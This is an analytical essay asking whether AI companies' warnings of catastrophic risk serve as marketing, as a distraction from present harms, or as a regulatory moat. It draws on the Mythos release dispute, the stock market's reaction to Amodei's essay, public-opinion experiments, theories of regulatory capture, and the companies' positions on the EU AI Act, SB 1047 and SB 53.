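Business customers matter more to these companies' revenue than television viewers do, but there is less evidence about them. They can try a model on their own work, and should learn more from that than from a speech about extinction. According to the abstract of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, Vinsel advised managers in 2023 to focus on the present because business futurists have a poor record of predicting what technology will do. He thought the predictions were leaving some observers "unreasonably excited or panicked". A manager who took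 that advice would ignore both the warnings and the promises.

### The Mythos dispute

The most specific accusation of marketing through fear concerns Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous to release and held private meetings about it in Washington. On 9 June the company began selling a model of the same class to the public (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

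Gary Marcus notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warning. Two months later, just as businesses were starting to limit their AI budgets, the company added some guardrails and let anyone use the model "for the right price". Marcus thinks this sequence looks bad. He had already questioned the original alarm in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, arguing that the demonstration ran with a protection switched off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that Anthropic had played the public "to a certain degree", and recalled rumors in 2024 that an OpenAI model was too dangerous to release.

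Even some harsh critics of AI alarm don't think the hacking danger is made up. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode calls the fear of extinction "completely unsubstantiated", but he accepts that automated hacking has reached a frightening new stage and that worry about it is "broadly authentic". In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in involved another company's AI, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic described Mythos accurately, but it makes the general warning about AI hacking much more credible than it was in June.

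Amodei responded in October while defending what Anthropic calls a race to the top, the idea that a company competing on safety will push its rivals to do the same. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, he said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Marcus counts two months because he starts from the public announcement, while Amodei probably starts from when the model was ready.

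Holding back a product is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because the company gives up sales. How many sales Anthropic gave up depends on whether it could have served the extra customers. Its defenders point out that its annual revenue rate rose from about $9 billion in December 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026 and that it could not keep up with demand, so it had no need of scare stories. But a company that already has more customers than it can serve loses little by withholding one more model, and it needs investors to pay for more computers. The revenue growth is also an ordinary explanation for the higher valuation, which makes it hard to say how much the warning added.

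If the announcement was a marketing campaign, it backfired badly in June. Three days after the public release, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) places this shutdown at the end of a six-month run of events that began with a 19,000-word warning essay. The warnings may not have caused the order, but when a company tells the government that its model is too dangerous to release, officials may well agree.

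### The first trading day after Amodei's essay

Share prices offer a partial test of whether warnings excite investors. Amodei published his September essay on a Saturday, so Monday 14 September was the first chance for American investors to trade on it. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, gives the changes that morning:

| Company or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chipmakers) | down almost 6% |
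| Intel, AMD and Marvell | down 5% to 6% |
| Nvidia | down more than 3% |
| Amazon | down about 1.6% |
| Meta | up about 1.4% |
| Microsoft | up 1.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | up almost 2% |

The Nasdaq, which includes many technology companies, fell 147 points, or less than 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

These numbers don't fit the idea that investors took the essay as either an advertisement for AI or an admission that would ruin the industry. Chipmakers should have gained in the first case, since more powerful AI means more demand for chips, and Alphabet should have fallen in the second, since it owns Google DeepMind.

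Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split by noting that Microsoft, Amazon and Google spend enormous sums on data centers, while Nvidia earns its money from that spending. If AI progress slows, Nvidia would lose orders, but the big buyers can stop building and keep earning from what they already have, so their costs fall while their revenue keeps rising. Luria compared this with Amazon's cutback in warehouse construction after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged.

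Dan Ives, another technology analyst, didn't think spending was in danger. He thought a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic would give Meta and other developers time to catch up, and that China wasn't slowing at all. That chance to catch up would also explain why Meta rose, but not why chipmakers fell. Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no company had announced a halt to training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Roytburg. If most investors agreed with him, the essay should have had little effect on prices, and something else must have moved them.

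Other news could also have lowered share prices that morning. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel after attacks by the Houthis, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds had touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again that week. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay for profits far in the future, and they hurt companies that borrow to build data centers. Chip shares also tend to fall further than others on bad days, so some of the 6% fall probably had nothing to do with Amodei. The economic news is a weaker explanation for the rise in Alphabet and Microsoft, although nervous investors sometimes move money into very large companies with steady profits.

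The table omits the companies that issued the warnings because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares (Anthropic filed to go public only in late October). Nobody could therefore observe how investors thought Amodei had affected his own company's value. The stock prices of the companies' shareholders are a poor substitute. Alphabet and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic, and one stock rose while the other fell.

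Amodei's essay also combined a claim of danger with a call to slow down, and the hype reading is about the claim of danger. Coxon's thread had been in the news since the previous Tuesday, so investors had already had most of a week to react to the idea that AI might kill everyone. The news on Monday was that the heads of several leading companies wanted to go slower. The market's response is therefore better evidence of how investors saw a slowdown than of whether warnings of danger raise a company's value.

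Economists usually handle such problems with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the rest of the market, subtract that expected move from its actual move on the day, and attribute the remainder to the news. If chip shares normally move twice as far as the market and the market falls 1%, they would attribute only a fall beyond 2% to the news. Averaging over many warnings would help further, because unrelated events such as a jump in oil prices don't coincide with every warning. The letters of 2023 and the Mythos announcement would be good candidates, though Amodei's essay of 12 September is a poor one on its own.

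The nearest precedent is consistent with what happened to the chip shares. In February 2026 an investment research firm published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI agents did so much of the work that consumers could no longer afford to spend. Millions of people viewed it, and journalists blamed it for a fall in the shares of large technology and financial companies. The writers were not AI executives and were not predicting extinction, but their story of extremely capable AI seems to have made investors sell.

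### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

A warning might also help a company by diverting attention, even if nobody thinks better of the product. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued this to the Associated Press in the report that ABC News carried in September. She said that talk of unproven threats puts Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position because it takes attention away from the environmental effects of data centers, uncontrolled hacking, mass surveillance and AI in warfare. Military AI systems, she said, "are already used to kill people". Hacking fits her argument poorly, since Amodei built his essay around the attack on Hugging Face. The other examples are more convincing, because someone worried about extinction has little reason to ask about a data center's water supply.

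AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, thinks AI companies change the subject as a strategy. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by predicting much larger harms to draw attention away from documented ones, whereas even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers.

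Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In 2023, the politicians negotiating the law were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium, which none of them observed. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of a statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed after the March call. Seconds afterward she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the act. Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, rather than planning all this in a secret meeting.

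The order of events is suggestive, but von der Leyen had other possible reasons to weaken the act, such as the fear that European companies would fall behind. The tobacco comparison also partly works against him. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy executives got their way by minimizing risks, so exaggerating them would be a strange strategy, and would likely bring more regulation of present-day AI too. They add that companies have reacted quickly to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024, for example, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

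Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the diversion argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

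One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about harms AI does now, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

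Headlines about catastrophe led people to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's rating of AI's capacity for present harm by 0.18 points. The rise in the third was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

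The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third experiment, which had a larger sample, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also consistently thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

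Hoes showed no obvious wish to defend the people who warn of extinction, and announced the result by saying that the public puts current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but otherwise welcomes the finding. It argues that one worry about AI usually reinforces another, so claims of distraction are generally false. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

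Her caution is justified, because rating scales are a weak test of crowding out. They let participants score every danger highly, while a newspaper has to choose which stories go on its front page. The first two experiments also asked people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the researchers based their published test of distraction on ratings. The experiments tested opinions after a single reading of five headlines, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. Bode complains that reporters covering Coxon's resignation hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation, which may be true even if every reader still cares about both.

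Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, report that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, a company would struggle to distract the public for long by talking about extinction. It might still distract a minister or a newspaper editor, and it wouldn't need to do so for long if a law was close to a vote.

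Crowding out would probably do the most damage in legislatures, which have limited hearings and staff. A good test would be to count the hearings, bills and enforcement officers devoted to each kind of harm before and after the warnings became prominent. California provides a little of this evidence. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller models. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53 on catastrophic risk, so the state acted on both kinds of harm. But such a count would miss what Kayser-Bril describes in Brussels, where von der Leyen moved from extinction to voluntary rules within a few seconds.

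## How safety rules could keep competitors out

On the moat reading, an AI company wants strict rules because they would hurt its competitors more than itself, whereas distracting lawmakers might spare it those rules. Most businesses complain about regulation, but economists have explained since the 1970s why some ask for it.

### Why a business would want regulation

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. One of his examples was the United States' limits on oil imports, which were officially meant to ensure enough domestic oil in a war and cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but Stigler argued that they didn't seek it because they would have had to share it with every new refiner.

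Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who may enter it. The federal board that regulated airlines had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate certificates, while the number of licensed carriers kept falling. The closest equivalent in AI would be a rule against developing or releasing certain models without a government license.

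The public reason for a rule can be genuine even when an industry wants the rule for other reasons. In the early 1930s railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited truck size and weight. Heavy trucks could damage poor roads, so the railroads had a respectable argument for the limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler compared weight limits across the country and found that they were tighter where railroads relied on short hauls, and looser where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks.

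Stigler also found that large firms don't get everything they want, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest could import only 3.8%. This is a reason to expect lawmakers to go easy on small AI companies too. Stigler's general claim is probably too sweeping. A retrospective that ProMarket published fifty years later lists overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses.

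*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a company gains from making its competitors' business more expensive. A company that tries to ruin competitors by selling below cost loses money at first and may never recover it. If the company raises its competitors' costs instead, they produce less, and the company can increase its price or sales right away, even if no competitor goes out of business. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard can exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

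Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. A rule that raises everyone's costs still benefits the dominant firm if the market price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

price rise = rise in small firms' cost of one more unit ÷ (1 + D ÷ (S × F))

Suppose a 1% price rise makes customers cut their purchases by 1% (D = 1) and small firms expand by 2% (S = 2), and small firms have 40% of the market (F = 0.4). A rule that adds $9 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by $4, and the dominant firm comes out ahead if the rule adds less than $4 to its own cost per unit. If customers can easily turn to something the rule doesn't cover, D might be 4, and the price would rise by only $1.50. An American AI company would therefore gain little from American rules if its customers could switch to free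 foreign models that the rules didn't reach.

The model undermines one argument for the against-interest reading, which is that a company must be sincere if it asks for rules that will cost it money. We can't infer much from the company's own costs until we compare them with what its competitors would have to pay.

According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Salop and Scheffman, like the early literature in general, mostly consider costs that grow with output. The cost of testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is mostly fixed, since it is about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do. A fixed cost doesn't change what a company charges for one more customer, but it can make the whole business unprofitable, so that small companies leave the market or never enter it.

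In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose expensive rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Regulators were also content with the laws because they were easy to administer.

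Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but it is useful here because it doesn't assume anyone is lying. The Baptists mean what they say, and the bootleggers can keep quiet. In the AI debate, one person can play both parts, as Dave Karpf thinks Amodei does.

### Who bears the cost

Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on safety tests, audits and reports. A company that spends $10 billion a year would barely notice, since the new cost is 0.1% of its spending. For a startup that spends $100 million, it is 10%. Now suppose the law exempts companies with revenue under $500 million:

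| Developer | Annual spending | Annual revenue | Burden if the law covers everyone | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $10 billion | $8 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Challenger | $1 billion | $600 million | 1% | 1% |
| Startup | $100 million | $50 million | 10% | None |

A rule protects established companies from newcomers only if it burdens the newcomers more. Under one version of the law, the $10 million requirement burdens the startup a hundred times as heavily as the leader, while under the other it burdens only the larger companies.

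A cost proportional to a company's size doesn't widen the gap between the leader and a startup. If the law also required developers to spend 1% of their budgets on safety research, the leader would pay 1.1% in total and a startup without an exemption would pay 11%, but the entire gap would still come from the fixed $10 million. So the things to look for are large fixed costs and the threshold that decides who pays them.

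The exemption in the example doesn't help the challenger, which pays ten times the share of its budget that the leader pays. Companies of that size are often the ones a leader fears most. Even companies of the same size can face different burdens, because only the added cost matters. If the leader already spends $10 million a year on these tests voluntarily, the law adds nothing to its costs, while an equally large competitor that doesn't run them has to pay the full amount. A company that is already careful can therefore gain from a rule that exempts every startup. Whether to call that a moat is debatable, since the competitor can remove the disadvantage by being equally careful.

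How much a safety rule burdens small firms also depends on the type of threshold it uses. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold based on the capabilities of today's best models will soon cover far more models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. He estimates that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper in a year. If that holds for training, a capability that costs $1 billion to build today would cost $10 million in two years, and a rule written for the richest companies would apply to startups. A threshold based on training computation would take longer to affect small firms, because better training methods don't make a given amount of computation cheaper, but it can miss advanced models. Ball notes that many existing thresholds would not have covered the first reasoning models,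 which owed much of their ability to a later stage of training. He prefers to regulate companies rather than models. An exemption based on revenue does this, since a startup keeps it until it earns a lot of money.

Open-weight models need to be considered separately because percentages can't capture some of the burdens on them. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for criminal uses and cut off customers who misuse it. A developer that has published its model's parameters often can't do either, as Ball points out, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. If a law required all developers to monitor users, a company like Anthropic could comply by doing what it already does, while an open-weight developer might have to stop publishing its models. Exempting small firms wouldn't solve this, because some open-weight developers are very large. The requirement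 could also hurt startups that are exempt themselves but build products on open-weight models.

Stigler also wrote that industries seek power over substitutes for their products, as butter producers would like to suppress margarine. For a company that charges for access to its model, a free model of similar quality is such a substitute.

A safety rule that burdens newcomers more than leading AI companies may still do little to protect the leaders. Training a frontier model costs so much that few newcomers could afford it even without the rule. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) think the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly partly for this reason. A $10 million compliance bill would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would triple the cost of adapting an existing model for $5 million. Leaders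 who wanted a moat would therefore mainly need the rule to cover companies that adapt existing models.

### The licensing proposal of 2023

The accusation that AI companies were using fear to build a moat became prominent after Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold, The Washington Times (2023) reported. He said lawmakers could set the threshold by computing power, but he preferred to base it on capabilities. He was reluctant to answer when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which capabilities worried him. Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

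Altman also told the senators that the pressure should be mostly on the leading companies, and that he didn't want to slow down startups or open-source projects. Whether his proposal would have spared them depends on details he left open. Ball estimates that small companies would cross a fixed capability threshold sooner than any other kind, unless the government kept raising it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked the idea in an essay that June, using Yandle's terms. He called people who sincerely fear AI the Baptists, and he called chief executives the bootleggers if they would make more money when the government protected a few approved AI companies from startups and open-source competition. In October Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, made a similar charge in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review*. He said that some large technology companies would rather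 not compete with open-source AI and were stoking fear of human extinction, which lobbyists used to argue for laws that would damage open-source AI.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, put less weight on motives. He argued in July 2023 that an AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. He thought that requiring such a guarantee would restrict the most powerful models to a few companies and officials, and that this concentration of power was itself a serious danger. He wanted the law to regulate harmful uses instead.

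Howard was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), which had come out that month and made the most detailed case for licensing at the time. Three of its six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other eighteen authors included a Microsoft executive, academics and policy researchers. The paper thanks Howard and Jack Clark of Anthropic for their feedback.

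The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed that governments help set safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to register and report, and give a regulator power to enforce the standards. One option was to license the release of such models, and possibly their development. The paper compared this with the rules for drugs, aircraft and banks, and said a license to develop might be necessary because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release. It also said licensing would make sense only for the highest-risk AI and could be excessive for the models of 2023.

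Anderljung and colleagues made much of the critics' case in their own paper. They warned that licensing could centralize power in the companies that got licenses, and that regulators who rely on private experts could drift toward the industry's positions. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, input from academics and civil society, and powers to stop abuses of market dominance. People who secretly want rules that shut out competitors don't usually publish these risks. Still, the warning had little downside for its writers if lawmakers ignored the suggested protections, and the company employees among them couldn't ensure that lawmakers adopted those protections.

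A license like this could easily burden newcomers more than large companies, because the expense of applying and the wait for approval don't shrink with the size of the applicant. A startup with a year's worth of cash could not survive many six-month reviews, while a large company could sell its older models in the meantime. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly if it proved dangerous, for example by not publishing its parameters until that seemed safe enough. That requirement would burden an open-weight developer much more than OpenAI. The design would have protected startups only if the threshold had stayed well above what they could build.

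Licensing could have worked as a moat, as the critics said, but that doesn't show that the companies proposed it for that reason. Some of the critics also had something to gain. Andreessen's firm invests in startups that a license requirement could have kept out of the market, and later in 2023 it announced that it would fund political candidates who agreed with it on technology.

Vipra and Korinek, writing for the Brookings Institution in September 2023, concluded that calls for regulation from Google and OpenAI could cement those companies' lead. They pointed out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had held up Europe's data protection law as a template for AI. Some analysts thought that law had helped large technology companies because smaller ones had more trouble complying. Korinek was also a lead author of the licensing paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, so at least one of that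 paper's prominent supporters took the moat problem seriously.

### Studies of capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and came about because industry influenced policymakers. Critics often use the term more loosely, for any law that an industry influenced. Under the paper's definition, a good law that a company lobbied for isn't capture, and neither is a bad law that officials came up with on their own. Some industry influence is unavoidable and even desirable, because companies have information that regulators need.

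Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, some of them in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what outcomes the industry wanted, then showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two researchers independently classified the answers.

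Most of the experts worried that industry would get rules that were too weak or no rules at all, the opposite of Andreessen's fear. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said AI developers weren't trying to build regulatory moats because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. The other said barriers to entry made no sense as a motive "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

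The first of those reasons is out of date because Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast since. The second has held up better for the most capable models, but it doesn't apply to a company that wants to suppress cheap open-weight substitutes. The sample was small and partly a convenience sample, so the count of three doesn't show how common the concern is among experts generally. It does suggest that people who followed AI lobbying closely in early 2024 didn't see moat-building as the main problem.

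The experts gave several reasons why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies might sincerely want to protect public safety. Another said large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new expenses while competitors have to catch up. The careful leader in the earlier example is in this position. A third said that supporting rules can be politically useful when a competitor is doing something unpopular.

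The experts also described how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in nine. Companies can use any of these to weaken a rule or strengthen one. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues caution against saying so while the debate is ongoing. They also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including Andreessen's, because the accusers seem to benefit from them.

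Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), as cited in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three have probably become more true since 2023. They are reasons to expect companies to have a lot of influence on AI rules, but they don't show whether companies will use it to make the rules stricter or looser.

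Dickinson's own example, California's consumer privacy law of 2018, shows how the two can happen together. A wealthy real-estate developer had financed a ballot measure on privacy, and legislators rushed to pass their own law to head it off. Industry lobbyists tried to shape the law rather than kill it, and they won softer requirements and favorable definitions. The law still imposed compliance costs on everyone, which large companies could absorb more easily than small ones. Dickinson does not think anybody acted in bad faith, but he is skeptical of nearly all laws written for particular technologies. The example is partly awkward for him, because the law would have been stricter without the lobbying.

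Ball writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades, and that large firms have more often exploited existing rules. He is more concerned that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would use a central AI regulator to protect themselves from AI. If he is right, the AI companies that called for an agency in 2023 were taking a considerable risk, because other industries might have captured it first.

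### Rules that favor large firms and are still worth having

Rules that help established companies may still do more good than harm overall, according to the economist Sam Peltzman, who built on Stigler's theory. He gives two examples in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Companies must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective, which is much easier for a large drug maker than for a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business. The drug example is contested. Dickinson thinks the agency is too strict, because people blame it for approving a harmful drug but rarely notice the patients who suffer while a good one is waiting for approval.

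Whether an AI safety rule is worth the harm it does to competition depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a licensing law costs the public $2 billion a year in higher prices, paperwork and lost inventions, and that an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the law covers its cost if it reduces the danger by a fifth. If the chance is 0.001%, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and the law would cost more than it saved even if it removed the danger completely. People who dismiss a safety rule as a moat often assume the danger is that small without arguing for it. They may be right, but a rule's benefit to OpenAI isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

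An established company could profit from a safety law because the law partly fails or because it works. Yandle's bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales because people kept drinking on Sundays, so their profits were a sign that the law was partly failing. An AI company could profit in the same way if a law banned open-weight models that help with hacking while the company kept selling a model that was just as useful to hackers. But if the law kept a reckless competitor from releasing a dangerous model, the company might gain customers because the law was working. The two cases look the same in the company's accounts, so critics would have to check whether the danger fell as well as how market share changed.

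Having fewer competitors could make AI either safer or less safe, according to Vipra and Korinek. Companies under less pressure to beat each other can spend more time on safety, and a regulator can watch three developers more easily than thirty. But a few dominant firms would also have more money to build powerful models quickly and more influence over the regulator.

Exempting small companies is the simplest protection against a moat, but if small developers can build dangerous models, an exemption leaves out some of the models the law is supposed to cover. Governor Newsom raised a version of this objection when he vetoed California's catastrophic-risk bill in 2024. The subsidies that Anderljung and colleagues suggested would avoid the problem. If the government paid $9.9 million of the startup's $10 million cost in the earlier example, the startup's burden would fall to 0.1%, the same as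 the leader's, and it would still have to do the tests. Fifty such startups would cost taxpayers about $495 million a year. A subsidy would not help an open-weight developer if no amount of money would let it comply with a rule, so lawmakers would still have to decide whether the danger justifies keeping some models private.

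## Which rules the companies have supported and opposed

Executives' motives are hard to infer from their speeches, but a bill's threshold and list of duties show whom it would burden. If the warnings are meant to build a regulatory moat, the leading companies should support rules that burden their competitors and oppose rules that burden themselves. If the warnings are sincere, the companies should accept some rules that burden them more than anyone else. Their record since 2022 fits neither description neatly, and OpenAI's record differs from Anthropic's.

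Most of the thresholds are based on the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used to train a model. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates.

| Rule | Who it covers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (2024) | Every developer selling in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Lobbied for lighter treatment in 2022, signed the code of practice in 2025 | Signed the code of practice in 2025 |
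| California's SB 1047 (veto, 2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Could "live with it" | Supported |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Nearly the same as SB 53 after late changes | Welcomed the final version | Criticized an early version, welcomed the final one |
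| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (failed, 2025) | All AI developers, by freeing them from state rules | Wanted federal policy to override state laws | Opposed |
| Anthropic's federal framework (proposal, June 2026) | Models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Published its own blueprint | Proposed it |

### Europe and SB 1047

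OpenAI asked for lighter rules in Europe before it asked for stricter ones in Washington. In September 2022, while European officials were negotiating the AI Act, the company sent them a seven-page paper, Billy Perrigo reported in Time in June 2023. Some officials wanted to class all general-purpose AI as high-risk, which would have required documentation, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as high-risk and gave their developers fewer duties.

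The high-risk label would have put the expense on a few large developers, mainly OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's alternative put more of it on the many companies that build hiring or medical software on top of those models. This is ordinary lobbying to pass on a cost, and it doesn't keep any competitor out.

The paper came out eight months before Altman asked for licensing in 2023, so he may have changed his mind in between. But eight days after the request, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. He seems to have preferred his own outline for regulation to the rules officials had already drafted.

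State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was a harder test, because it was the first American bill with real penalties for catastrophic risk. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Startups that adapted another company's large model would have been covered only if they spent more than $10 million doing so.

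OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, even though a company that wanted a moat had some reason to support it. The bill would have burdened Meta more than OpenAI, because Meta publishes its models' parameters and can't control what others do with them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024 that it would slow progress and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticize a single provision, and that companies couldn't avoid the bill by leaving California because it applied to any company doing business there. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, told state officials that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

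OpenAI's opposition is evidence against the moat-building explanation, at least for this kind of rule. It also weakens the case that Altman's earlier warnings showed OpenAI would make real sacrifices to reduce the danger. Someone can sincerely fear AI and still oppose a particular bill, but Kwon's objection was mostly about which government should act, and Congress wasn't close to acting.

In July 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments to California's SB 1047, including an end to the proposed state agency for frontier models and tighter limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of them. Anthropic would have been one of the few companies the bill covered, so the amendments reduced the bill's demands on Anthropic itself. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain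 of this". This was lukewarm support, though more than Google, Meta or OpenAI gave.

Musk backed the bill outright while his AI company, xAI, was building a computer cluster large enough to put its next models over the bill's threshold. His endorsement was probably the one most clearly against a company's interest, although xAI was behind OpenAI at the time and might have gained from anything that slowed the leader.

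### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After Newsom's veto, California passed SB 53, a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious safety incidents and publish basic information about each model. The law doesn't require outside audits.

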